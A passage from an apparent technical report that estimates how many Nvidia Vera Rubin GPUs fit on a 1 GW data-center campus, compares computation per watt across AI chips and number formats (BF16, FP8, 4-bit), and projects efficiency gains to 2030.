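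### Vera Rubin GPUs on the 1 GW campus

The table applies each planning method to the campus with a 1 GW grid connection. The first three rows add 14% for equipment outside the GPU racks. The third row also assumes that racks need 10% less than their rating, similar to Meta's allowance. The last row uses Nvidia's 2,270 W for all IT equipment.

| How the operator plans | IT power per GPU | GPUs at a peak PUE of 1.2 | GPUs at a peak PUE of 1.1 |
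| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every rack reserves its Max-P rating | 3,590 W | 232,000 | 253,000 |
| Every rack reserves its Max-Q rating | 3,010 W | 277,000 | 302,000 |
| Max-Q, with 10% less reserved per rack | 2,750 W | 303,000 | 331,000 |
| MaxLPS, Nvidia's inference example | 2,270 W | 367,000 | 400,000 |

Estimates for the campus range from 232,000 to 400,000 GPUs. For training, the most reasonable estimate is about 300,000, or 3.3 kW of all-in power per GPU, assuming the Max-Q setting and a site that rarely needs chillers. Going much beyond 330,000 would require either running the chips well below Max-Q or having enough energy storage to cover the calculation phases.

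The GPU counts also overstate the differences in computation, because GPUs run slower at lower power settings. Max-Q cuts the chip's power by about 22%, from 2,300 W to 1,800 W. If Rubin responds to lower power as Meta projected for the GB200, each GPU would lose about 9% of its speed. The campus would then have 19% more GPUs than at Max-P but only about 9% more computation.

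## Computation per watt in the chips of 2022 to 2026

The roughly 300,000 Rubin GPUs that would fit on the 1 GW campus have a combined peak speed of 1.2e21 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (BF16), 5.3e21 with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and 10.5e21 with 4-bit numbers. For each watt of site power, a Rubin GPU does about 1.9 times as many FLOP/s as an H100 in BF16 and about 4.2 times as many in FP8. Most frontier training now seems to use FP8, so the larger gain is probably the relevant one.

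### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, a few bits store the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, store its digits. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. A common 8-bit format has 4 and 3. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's chips has 2 and 1, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

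BF16 became the usual format for large models because it covers the same range as a 32-bit number. The older 16-bit format, FP16, has a narrower range and needs an extra scaling step to avoid losing accuracy, as *FP8-LM* (2023) explains.

Eight sizes are too few to describe a model's weights, so chips store 4-bit numbers in blocks that share a scale factor. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers has its own 8-bit scale, according to the company's study *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). If the largest number in a block is 0.012, the scale is 0.002 and the chip stores 0.012 as 6. It stores 0.0071 as 4, which it reads back as 0.008, and it rounds 0.0003 to zero. The shared scale adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number, and FP8 takes about 1.8 times as much memory.

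### Why fewer bits mean more FLOP/s

A chip's matrix units can take in only a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so halving the size of each number doubles how many numbers they can take in. The multiplier circuits also shrink, roughly with the square of the number of mantissa digits, so designers can fit more of them into the same area and each multiplication takes less energy.

The doubling is a rule of thumb, since designers choose how much of the chip to devote to each format. Blackwell GPUs process 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. Arithmetic in 4-bit is twice as fast as in 8-bit on the GB200 and three times as fast on the GB300. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16.

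Rubin has about 1.6 times as many transistors as the GB300's GPU, according to chuanli11, and is also 1.6 times as fast in BF16. It is 3.5 times as fast in FP8, so a developer who trains in BF16 gets less than half the speedup available in FP8.

### Dense and sparse speeds

Nvidia doubles some of its listed speeds for sparsity, including the H100's, but not all of them. For example, it lists a GB200 rack at 360 petaFLOPS (360e15 FLOP/s) in BF16 and a Vera Rubin rack at 288, but the GB200 figure is sparse (doubled) and the Rubin figure is dense (not doubled). The GB200 rack's dense figure is 180, so the Rubin rack is 60% faster.

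Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet lists each Rubin GPU at 50 petaFLOPS for inference and 35 petaFLOPS for training, both in 4-bit precision, but only the training figure is for dense computation.

Some comparisons mix formats as well. Nvidia describes the GB300's GPU as 7.5 times as fast as an H100, but that ratio compares 15 petaFLOPS in 4-bit with 2 petaFLOPS in 8-bit. With both chips in 8-bit, the ratio is 2.5.

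The table lists dense peak speeds per chip, in units of 1e15 FLOP/s.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit | Chip TDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | Not supported | 700 W |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 1,200 W |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1,400 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Google Ironwood | Not listed | About 4.6 | Not supported | Not listed |
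| Google TPU 8t | Not listed | About 6.3 | 12.6 | Not listed |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Not listed | 1.3 | Not listed | Not listed |

The GB300 adds 4-bit speed and memory to the GB200, while its FP8 and BF16 speeds are unchanged, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms.

The two Google rows involve some inference. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives 42.5e18 FLOP/s for a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips, or 4.6e15 per chip, without naming the format. The format is probably FP8, because Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, present native 4-bit arithmetic as new in the TPU 8t, Ironwood's successor. They write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the matrix unit's speed, which implies about 6.3e15 FLOP/s in FP8 for the TPU 8t.

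For Trainium2, Amazon advertises 20.8 petaFLOPS in FP8 for a server with 16 chips.

### Peak speed per watt

TDP covers only the chip. Rubin appears twice in the next table because its TDP depends on the power setting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reported a rise in TDP from 1,800 W to 2,300 W, based on an unofficial source. Nvidia's data sheet doesn't specify which setting Rubin's peak speeds apply to. The table's figures are in 1e12 FLOP/s per watt of TDP.

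| Chip and TDP | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | |
| GB200, 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| GB300, 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin, 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Rubin, 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

If Rubin needs 2,300 W to reach its listed speeds, the figures in the 1,800 W row are too high. With the 9% slowdown assumed earlier for the lower power setting, the FP8 figure in that row would be 8.8 instead of 9.7.

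The GB300 is less efficient than the GB200 in FP8 because its TDP is 200 W higher and its FP8 speed is the same. Lower-power versions of a chip tend to be more efficient. EPRI calculated that a 1,000 W version of the B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100. The 1,200 W version in a GB200 rack is 47% more efficient than the H100.

The next table gives FLOP/s per watt of site power, calculated by dividing the same speeds by all-in power per accelerator. The Nvidia rows assume a peak PUE of 1.2. The Trainium2 row uses the site capacity and chip count that EPRI gives for Amazon's Project Rainier.

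| Chip | Site power per chip | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1,700 W | 0.58 | 1.2 | |
| GB200 | 2,500 W | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| GB300 | 2,610 W | 0.96 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Rubin, lower power setting | 3,610 W | 1.1 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| Rubin, higher power setting | 4,310 W | 0.93 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Trainium2 | 1,125 W | | 1.2 | |

Nvidia's reference site has more computation per watt than any row here. For a 100 MW campus with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia lists 160e18 FLOP/s in BF16, 700e18 in FP8 and 1,400e18 in 4-bit, or 1.6e12, 7e12 and 14e12 FLOP/s per watt of site power. These totals are 40,000 times the full speed of one GPU. But with that many GPUs sharing 100 MW, each would have to run well below even the lower power setting, so 4.8e12 in FP8 is a better estimate for training than 7e12.

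Google doesn't publish the power ratings needed for a TPU row. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for the TPU 8t. If that compares the new chip's 4-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed, the entire gain comes from the number format. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google got the twofold gain with mixed-precision training, since some functions can't use 4-bit numbers. That suggests a more realistic comparison, but the format used for the Ironwood baseline remains unclear.

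### From H100 to Rubin in each format

Dividing Rubin's figures by the H100's gives very different answers depending on the format and the definition of power:

| Basis of comparison | BF16 on both | FP8 on both | H100 in FP8, Rubin in 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per chip | 4.0× | 8.8× | 17.7× |
| Per watt of TDP, Rubin at 1,800 W | 1.6× | 3.4× | 6.9× |
| Per watt of TDP, Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.2× | 2.7× | 5.4× |
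| Per watt of site power, lower setting | 1.9× | 4.2× | 8.3× |
| Per watt of site power, higher setting | 1.6× | 3.5× | 7.0× |

The gains per watt of site power are larger than the gains per watt of TDP because Rubin needs about 2 W of site power per watt of TDP, compared with 2.4 W for the H100.

Nvidia also projects that Vera Rubin could train a model with 10 trillion parameters using a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times the GB200's in both FP8 and 4-bit, so Nvidia seems to assume low-precision training and some gain from faster memory and links. Four times the speed per GPU would mean about 2.8 times the speed per watt of site power at the lower setting. For ordinary workloads not tuned for Rubin, chuanli11 guesses that each GPU would run at 1.5–2 times the speed of a GB300.

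On the 1 GW campus, 300,000 Rubin GPUs running for 100 days at 35% of peak would do 3.6e27 FLOP in BF16 and 1.6e28 in FP8. The BF16 total is the same as the earlier estimate for a campus of H100s in FP8, so a developer that replaced its H100s with Rubin GPUs drawing the same total power and went back from FP8 to BF16 would gain almost no FLOP.

### What developers train in

According to *FP8-LM*, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and the open model BLOOM were all trained in BF16. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model mostly in FP8 and described the method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

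How many other labs have switched is less clear, because labs rarely publish their number formats. Epoch AI judges that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, and Nvidia's NVFP4 study calls FP8 training "widely adopted". In August 2025, however, EPRI modeled the switch to 8-bit as a possibility over the following five years. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes BF16 as standard practice and FP8 as more aggressive, but considers FP8 essential for training large mixture-of-experts models efficiently. Epoch's judgment is more recent than EPRI's forecast and fits DeepSeek's example, so FP8 is a reasonable default for a frontier run in 2026.

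The main concern about low precision is that rounding errors could make the model learn less from the same data. Researchers check this by comparing the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, in two runs that differ only in number format. DeepSeek made this comparison for FP8 with two mixture-of-experts models, and *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) made it with a much smaller model. Most of the evidence for 4-bit training comes from Nvidia. Its NVFP4 study covers a 12-billion-parameter model, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several 4-bit recipes on two models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes Nvidia's largest 4-bit run.

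| Source | Model (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Formats compared | Loss gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | FP8 and BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | FP8 and BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe* | 1.5 billion | 0.16 trillion | FP8 and BF16 | Nearly none |
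| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 and FP8 | Under 1%, rising to just over 1.5% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 and BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | NVFP4 and BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | NVFP4 and BF16 | Under 0.4% on average |

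"Active" parameters are the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token, a token being a short piece of text.

The loss gap in the 12-billion-parameter test had little effect on most benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored lower on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, a difference Nvidia suspects is noise.

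That test is evidence about accuracy, not speed. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia's earlier work simulated 4-bit rounding around ordinary BF16 multiplications, while the Nemotron 3 models use the chips' native 4-bit arithmetic.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia took saved copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16 and trained for another 74 billion tokens, instead of training a second full model in BF16. The gap measures only the loss those short continuations recovered, so it may understate the advantage of training in BF16 from the start. The run also became unstable late in training, but switching to BF16 didn't fix the problem, so the 4-bit format probably didn't cause it.

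Developers can also finish a 4-bit run in higher precision. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia tried this on a smaller model in the same family, switching to 8-bit for the last 1.6 trillion tokens of the test. The loss improved but benchmark scores didn't, so Nvidia kept 4-bit for the whole run.

### What stays in higher precision

"FP8 training" and "4-bit training" both mean mixed precision. The low-precision part is the multiplication of large matrices in the model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic takes place. In Nvidia's 4-bit recipe, several other parts keep 16 or 32 bits:

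- the master copy of the weights, the accumulated gradients (the adjustments the model learns from each batch) and the optimizer's records, all in 32-bit
- the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back
- normalization and other steps that don't multiply large matrices
- the attention calculations, in which the model weighs the tokens in its input against each other
- about 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network

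The master weights need many bits because each training step changes them only slightly. In a 4-bit weight, most of those changes would round to zero.

The last 15% matters for stability. When Agrusa and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in 4-bit, it diverged after about 300 billion tokens, meaning its loss rose instead of falling. Short tests can miss this. In their experiments, the ranking of 4-bit recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on.

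Researchers are still working out which parts of attention can use 4-bit numbers. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) found that 4-bit numbers work for the matrix product that scores how relevant tokens are to each other, but that the product applying those scores to the tokens' content needs BF16.

Even a small share of BF16 work slows a chip a great deal if its BF16 speed is low. The peak speed for a mixture is:

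Effective peak = 1 ÷ (low-precision share ÷ low-precision speed + BF16 share ÷ BF16 speed)

With 85% of the FLOP in 4-bit and 15% in BF16, a Rubin GPU has an effective peak of about 16e15 FLOP/s, less than half its 4-bit rating and slightly below its FP8 rating of 17.5e15. Nvidia recommends either BF16 or an 8-bit format for the sensitive layers. Using 8-bit for that 15% raises the effective peak to about 30e15. An FP8 run with 5% of its FLOP in BF16 would have an effective peak of 15e15, 14% below the FP8 rating.

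These are upper limits, and measured speedups can be much smaller. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model that trained in NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion of a planned 6 trillion tokens, then switched to BF16. Training was only about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16, although Blackwell GPUs do 4-bit multiplications four to six times as fast. If the work moved to 4-bit ran four times as fast, it must have taken only 22% of the training time in BF16, with other calculations, memory and communication taking the rest. Converting numbers to 4-bit probably also reduced the gain.

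Applying a standard utilization figure to the 4-bit peak would greatly overstate the training compute of a run like that. If a GB200 run reaches 35% of peak in BF16 and then speeds up by 20% in 4-bit, it is at about 10% of the 4-bit peak, so assuming 35% would overstate its training compute more than threefold. Large models that spend more of their time on matrix multiplication should speed up more in 4-bit. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* finds that, for DeepSeek-V3, FP8 also saves about 16 GB of memory per GPU and speeds up the transfer of parameters between GPUs.

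### What a low-precision FLOP is worth

A 4-bit FLOP counts the same as a BF16 FLOP in the total, but the model may learn less from it. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposes that training in lower precision acts like having fewer parameters. Its results suggest that a larger model in lower precision can still be the best use of a fixed budget. *QuEST* (2025) fitted a similar formula and found that parameters are worth the most per bit at about 4 bits, slightly more than at 3 and consistently more than at higher precisions.

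These are fits to experiments, and researchers don't agree on the mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that no theory yet establishes whether low precision reduces a model's effective size or adds error to it.

A rough way to price a loss gap is to ask how much extra compute would close it. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, in the work that produced Chinchilla, predicts loss from the number of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*):

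Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

For 55 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.858. Doubling the compute, by multiplying both *N* and *D* by 1.41, lowers it to 1.841, or by 0.9%. Loss falls so slowly at this scale that small gaps are expensive:

| Loss gap | Extra compute needed to close it | Value of a low-precision FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25%, DeepSeek's upper limit for FP8 | About 20% | About 0.84 BF16 FLOP |
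| 0.4%, Nemotron 3 Ultra's upper limit for 4-bit | About 34% | About 0.75 BF16 FLOP |
| 1.5%, the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of its run | About 120% | About 0.45 FP8 FLOP |

The top two rows use Nemotron 3 Ultra's size, and the last row uses the smaller model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to older models that use all their parameters for every token, so the results are only a rough guide.

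FP8 looks worthwhile, since it doubles the H100's speed and quadruples Rubin's while reducing each FLOP's value by at most about a sixth. The case for 4-bit is weaker. When the increase in loss is converted into compute, the 12-billion-parameter model lost slightly more by using 4-bit instead of FP8 than it would have gained from Rubin's doubled speed. But its benchmark scores barely changed, which suggests that this conversion overstates the damage. The gap between 4-bit and FP8 was also much smaller in Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is closer in size to a frontier model.

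### Comparing training compute across years

The number format makes little difference when comparing the training compute of models. A BF16 run from 2022 and an FP8 run from 2026 with the same total FLOP differ by perhaps 20% at most in how much the model learns, which is small compared with the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute of frontier models. A 4-bit total might need to be reduced by about a quarter to be comparable.

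The format matters far more for comparing hardware. Epoch AI measures data centers in H100-equivalents, dividing a site's total 8-bit speed by the H100's 1.979e15 FLOP/s. A GB200 or GB300 GPU therefore counts as 2.5 H100s and a Rubin GPU as 8.8, but in BF16 a Rubin GPU would count as only 4. A site with a million H100-equivalents of Rubin GPUs has about 113,000 GPUs, which in BF16 would be as fast as 457,000 H100s.

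The unit also ignores 4-bit speed, so it leaves out the GB300's 4-bit advantage over the GB200. This is reasonable while most training uses FP8, but the unit would undercount GB300s if frontier labs moved to 4-bit training.

The site power needed per H100-equivalent also varies by chip. It is 1,700 W with H100s, about 1,000 W with GB200s and about 410 W with Rubin GPUs at the lower power setting. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the 1 GW campus could therefore hold 590,000, 1 million or 2.4 million H100-equivalents, respectively.

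## Computation per watt by 2030

If past trends continue, the newest accelerators of 2030 will do 2.5 to 3.8 times as many FLOP/s per watt as those of 2026. A 1 GW campus filled with them would peak at 1.3e22 to 2.0e22 FLOP/s in FP8, compared with 5.3e21 for the same campus filled with Rubin GPUs. A campus that fills up over several years would reach about two-thirds of that, because its older buildings would still hold older chips.

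### Trend estimates

Most forecasts use growth rates from EPRI's 2025 report, which Epoch AI prepared. The slowest rate comes from Hobbhahn and colleagues' dataset of 47 GPUs used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023, whose FLOP/s per watt improved by 26% a year, with a confidence interval of 23–29%. Epoch's own set of nine widely used AI chips improved by 40% a year, with an interval of 30–60%. The larger dataset gives a more precise estimate, but the smaller one may better represent the chips that frontier labs buy.

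Comparisons of individual chips don't establish a single rate of improvement in computation per watt. The 1,000 W version of the B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, a gain that took about two years, or 27% a year. Google's TPU v6 is 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, which came out 13 months earlier.

EPRI averages 26% and 40% to get 33%, its low scenario. Its high scenario adds a one-time doubling from a switch to 8-bit training, spread over five years:

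1.33 × 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.52, or 52% a year

The table applies each rate to the four years from 2026 to 2030. The last column starts from 300,000 Rubin GPUs on 1 GW of site power. The table includes Koomey's law, a long-run trend for computers in general, for comparison.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Growth over four years | Peak of a 1 GW campus, FP8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 GPUs, 2010–2023 | 26% | 2.5× | 1.3e22 FLOP/s |
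| Koomey's law since 2000 | 30% | 2.9× | 1.5e22 FLOP/s |
| EPRI, low scenario | 33% | 3.1× | 1.6e22 FLOP/s |
| Nine leading AI chips | 40% | 3.8× | 2.0e22 FLOP/s |
| EPRI, high scenario | 52% | 5.3× | 2.8e22 FLOP/s |

The interval around the 40% estimate is much wider than the gaps between most of the rows. Growth of 30% a year would give 2.9×, and 60% would give 6.6×.

### Counting the 8-bit gain only once

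The 52% rate is too high for a forecast that starts in FP8. EPRI started from the 16-bit training common in 2025, so its rate includes a doubling from the switch to FP8. That doubling adds about 15% a year, or a factor of 2^(4/5) ≈ 1.74 over four years. The Rubin campus's 5.3e21 FLOP/s is already an FP8 figure, so it includes the whole gain. Dividing the 52% rate's four-year growth factor of 5.3 by 1.74 gives about 3.1, the same as in the 33% scenario.

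Starting from BF16 doesn't solve the problem. The Rubin campus peaks at 1.2e21 FLOP/s in BF16, and four years of 52% annual growth would raise that to 6.4e21, only about 20% more than the same chips reach in FP8. EPRI assumed that 8-bit arithmetic would double FLOP/s, but on Rubin it increases them 4.4-fold.

The 52% rate is more plausible if frontier labs move to 4-bit training. A Rubin GPU that does 85% of its FLOP in 4-bit and the rest in 8-bit has an effective peak of about 30e15 FLOP/s, or 1.74 times its FP8 speed. The high scenario could therefore describe chips that improve by 33% a year plus a move to 4-bit training by 2030. Each 4-bit FLOP would probably improve the model less than an 8-bit one.

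### Where the gains since 2022 came from

The H100 entered full production in late 2022, and Nvidia scheduled Rubin's volume shipments for the second half of 2026. Spreading the improvement between them over four years gives these annual rates:

| Basis | BF16 | FP8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per watt of chip TDP, Rubin at 1,800 W | 12% | 36% |
| Per watt of chip TDP, Rubin at 2,300 W | 5% | 28% |
| Per watt of site power, lower setting | 17% | 43% |
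| Per watt of site power, higher setting | 12% | 37% |

Nvidia's chips kept up with the trend estimates in FP8 but in BF16 fell well behind even the slowest of them. The BF16 column is the fairer comparison with EPRI's 33%, which excludes gains from changing number formats.

Blackwell and Rubin both have two large dies, so comparing them shows what better transistors contribute. BF16 speed and transistor count both rose by 60%, so each transistor does no more 16-bit work than before. All-in power per GPU rose by 38% from the GB300 to Rubin's lower power setting. BF16 speed per watt therefore improved by a factor of 1.6 ÷ 1.38, or about 1.16, in one generation.

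FP8 speed rose 3.5-fold. A factor of 1.6 came from adding transistors, and the remaining factor of 2.2 came from a design that does more 8-bit work per transistor. Chip designers can also save space by dropping features that few people use. According to SemiAnalysis, programmers mostly ignored the sparsity mode that Nvidia used to double its speed ratings, because it forces half the values to zero and reduces accuracy. AMD removed the mode from some low-precision formats on its MI355X to save silicon area.

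Larger chips help in a different way, by spreading power over more silicon so that each transistor can switch more slowly at a lower voltage. The H100 has one die and draws 700 W, while a GB200 GPU has two and draws 1,200 W, or 600 W per die. Each Blackwell die is about 1.26 times as fast as an H100 and uses 14% less power, which together give the 1.47-fold gain per watt of TDP. Doubling the silicon and the power together would not let a campus with a fixed power supply run more computation, because it would only put the same computation into half as many packages.

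The equipment around the chip also became more efficient. Site power per watt of TDP fell from 2.4 W for the H100 to 2.0 W for Rubin, which improves computation per watt by a factor of 1.2. There isn't much more to gain here. EPRI estimates that eliminating all the overhead inside servers would be worth two or three years of normal chip progress, and an operator could only do that once.

The biggest of these gains from Blackwell to Rubin came from the redesign for 8-bit arithmetic, and it is probably the hardest to repeat. A similar gain would most likely have to come from 4-bit training. For a campus that keeps training in FP8, 26% a year therefore looks like a safer assumption than 40%, and even 26% is faster than the improvement in BF16 since 2022.

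### Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's roadmap has Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. In 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra with Kyber, its 600 kW rack of 144 GPUs. Data Center Dynamics reported that the rack performs 15e18 FLOP/s in 4-bit for inference and 5e18 FLOP/s in FP8 for training.

Nvidia claimed a 14-fold improvement over the GB300 NVL72. That figure compares whole racks, and the new rack has twice as many GPUs and each GPU has twice as many dies. heise online's *Kyber Rack* reports that Rubin Ultra has four compute dies of 800 mm² instead of two, and roughly twice the speed as a result. The rest of the improvement, a factor of 3.5, is the step from Blackwell to Rubin:

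2 (GPUs per rack) × 2 (dies per GPU) × 3.5 (Rubin over Blackwell) = 14

The Kyber rack also draws 4.4 times as much power as a GB300 rack, so the improvement per watt is about 3.1-fold. Most of that is already available in 2026 from Vera Rubin:

| Rack | Power | FP8 speed | FP8 FLOP/s per watt of rack power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | 0.36e18 | 2.7e12 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, lower setting | 190 kW | 1.26e18 | 6.6e12 |
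| Vera Rubin NVL72, higher setting | 230 kW | 1.26e18 | 5.5e12 |
| Rubin Ultra, as announced in 2025 | 600 kW | 5e18 | 8.3e12 |
| Rubin Ultra, two-die version | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Feynman | Not published | Not published | Not published |

By these numbers, Rubin Ultra would do 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computation per watt as Vera Rubin, which would match or beat most of the trend estimates for a year's progress. The actual gain could be smaller, though. Each Rubin Ultra die has the same FP8 speed as a Rubin die but gets only 1.04 kW of rack power, compared with 1.3–1.6 kW in a Vera Rubin rack. Lower overhead might explain part of the difference, but the dies might also run below their listed speed. The 600 kW figure is also early. Rubin's TDP reportedly rose by 28% before launch, and a similar rise for the Kyber rack would take it to about 770 kW and 6.5e12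 FLOP/s per watt, no better than Vera Rubin at its lower power setting.

The four-die chip may not ship. In April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report that factories were planning for two dies. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) reported, citing SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia had canceled the four-die design because joining and cooling four dies of that size is too difficult to manufacture. The replacement would be about half as fast. A week later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relayed a second SemiAnalysis report, which attributed the delay to problems with the circuit board that connects the GPUs to the switches. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not specify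 which version of the roadmap it meant.

Halving the number of dies in each package wouldn't necessarily reduce computation per watt, since a package with half the speed should need roughly half the power. But it would remove most of the announced speedup, which comes from the extra dies. A two-die Rubin Ultra would be close to a Rubin GPU with faster memory, and its peak FLOP/s per watt could be almost the same as Rubin's. An operator planning for 2027 should probably assume Vera Rubin's efficiency plus a few percent.

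Nvidia still seems interested in larger packages. *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (Kampman, 2026) describes a scientific computing chip that Nvidia plans for 2028. The chip's core count implies four dies.

### Feynman

Nvidia hasn't published a speed or power figure for Feynman, so nobody can calculate its computation per watt yet. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* lists die stacking and custom memory as the only details Nvidia has given about the chip itself. Patel and colleagues expect Feynman to use TSMC's A16 manufacturing process and hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies directly and shortens the path between them.

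If Rubin Ultra doesn't improve on Rubin's FLOP/s per watt, Feynman would have to deliver two years of progress at once. That means 1.6 times Rubin's FLOP/s per watt for annual growth of 26%, 1.8 times for 33%, or 2.0 times for 40%.

Nvidia's last two steps of that length brought quite different gains in efficiency. The GB200 does about 1.7 times as many FLOP/s per watt of site power as the H100 in both BF16 and FP8. Rubin does about 2.4 times as many as the GB200 in FP8, but only 1.1 times as many in BF16. Feynman could therefore keep pace with the trend if its gain per watt matches the GB200's, or if it favors low-precision arithmetic even more than Rubin does. It would fall well short if it gained only as much per watt as Rubin did in BF16.

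The roadmap also stops two years before 2030. The Next Platform expects a "Feynman Ultra" at some point, but Nvidia hasn't discussed one.

### What slows the gains

Much of the past improvement came from lowering the voltage, because switching energy rises with the square of the voltage. It is also proportional to the transistor's capacitance. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if chipmakers shrink a transistor to 70% of its length and width, they can lower the voltage to 70% too. Capacitance falls to about 70% as well, so the switching energy falls to

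0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34 of its previous value.

In the mid-2000s, chipmakers stopped being able to lower voltage in proportion to transistor size. A transistor at too low a voltage doesn't turn off completely, and the leakage from billions of them wastes a lot of power. Voltages have fallen only slowly since then. At constant voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size cuts switching energy to 0.7 of its previous value, compared with 0.34 when voltage falls in proportion. Chipmakers therefore need three such shrinks to save as much energy as one used to.

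Koomey's law, the trend in computers' energy efficiency, slowed in roughly the same period. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years between 1950 and 2000 (55% a year) and has doubled about every 2.6 years since (30% a year). Over four years, the old rate gives a 5.8-fold gain and the new one 2.9-fold. The new rate is close to the 26% in the GPU dataset, which suggests that GPUs as a group don't improve much faster than other computers.

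Moving data also takes a lot of energy, and smaller transistors reduce that energy less than they reduce the energy used for arithmetic. The four-die Rubin Ultra would have read and written its memory at 32 TB/s, which is 256 trillion bits per second. Each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) needed to move one bit would add 256 W per GPU. At an illustrative 4 picojoules, memory traffic alone would take about 1,000 W, a quarter of each GPU's share of the 600 kW rack. The Next Platform notes that this type of memory could in theory run twice as fast and suspects that Nvidia slowed it down to limit power and heat.

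Lower precision also helps, because a 4-bit number takes about half as much energy to move as an 8-bit one. Stacked dies should help too, by bringing memory closer to the arithmetic units. Links between GPUs may reduce computation per watt. Feynman's largest planned system joins 1,152 GPUs across eight racks with optical links, which use power without adding peak FLOP/s.

Memory supply adds uncertainty. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering slower or smaller memory stacks for Rubin Ultra because of shortages and doubts about whether the newest type will be ready. The newest type would run at 14–16 Gb/s per pin and the fallback at only 11–12 Gb/s, about the same as the fastest memory on Rubin. Slower memory wouldn't change the peak FLOP/s per watt on the data sheet, but the chips would spend more of their time waiting for data.

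Physical limits shouldn't stop efficiency gains before 2030. EPRI cites a 2023 estimate by Ho and colleagues that current types of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient, with a median of 200. Even a 50-fold gain would take about 15 years at 30% annual improvement, or 10 years at 50%. Gains could still slow well before reaching a limit, as they did after 2000.

### Why a campus lags its newest chips

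These rates describe the best chip on the market. Large campuses open one building at a time, and each building usually holds whatever chips were available when it opened. A site's computation per watt is the average of its buildings, weighted by power.

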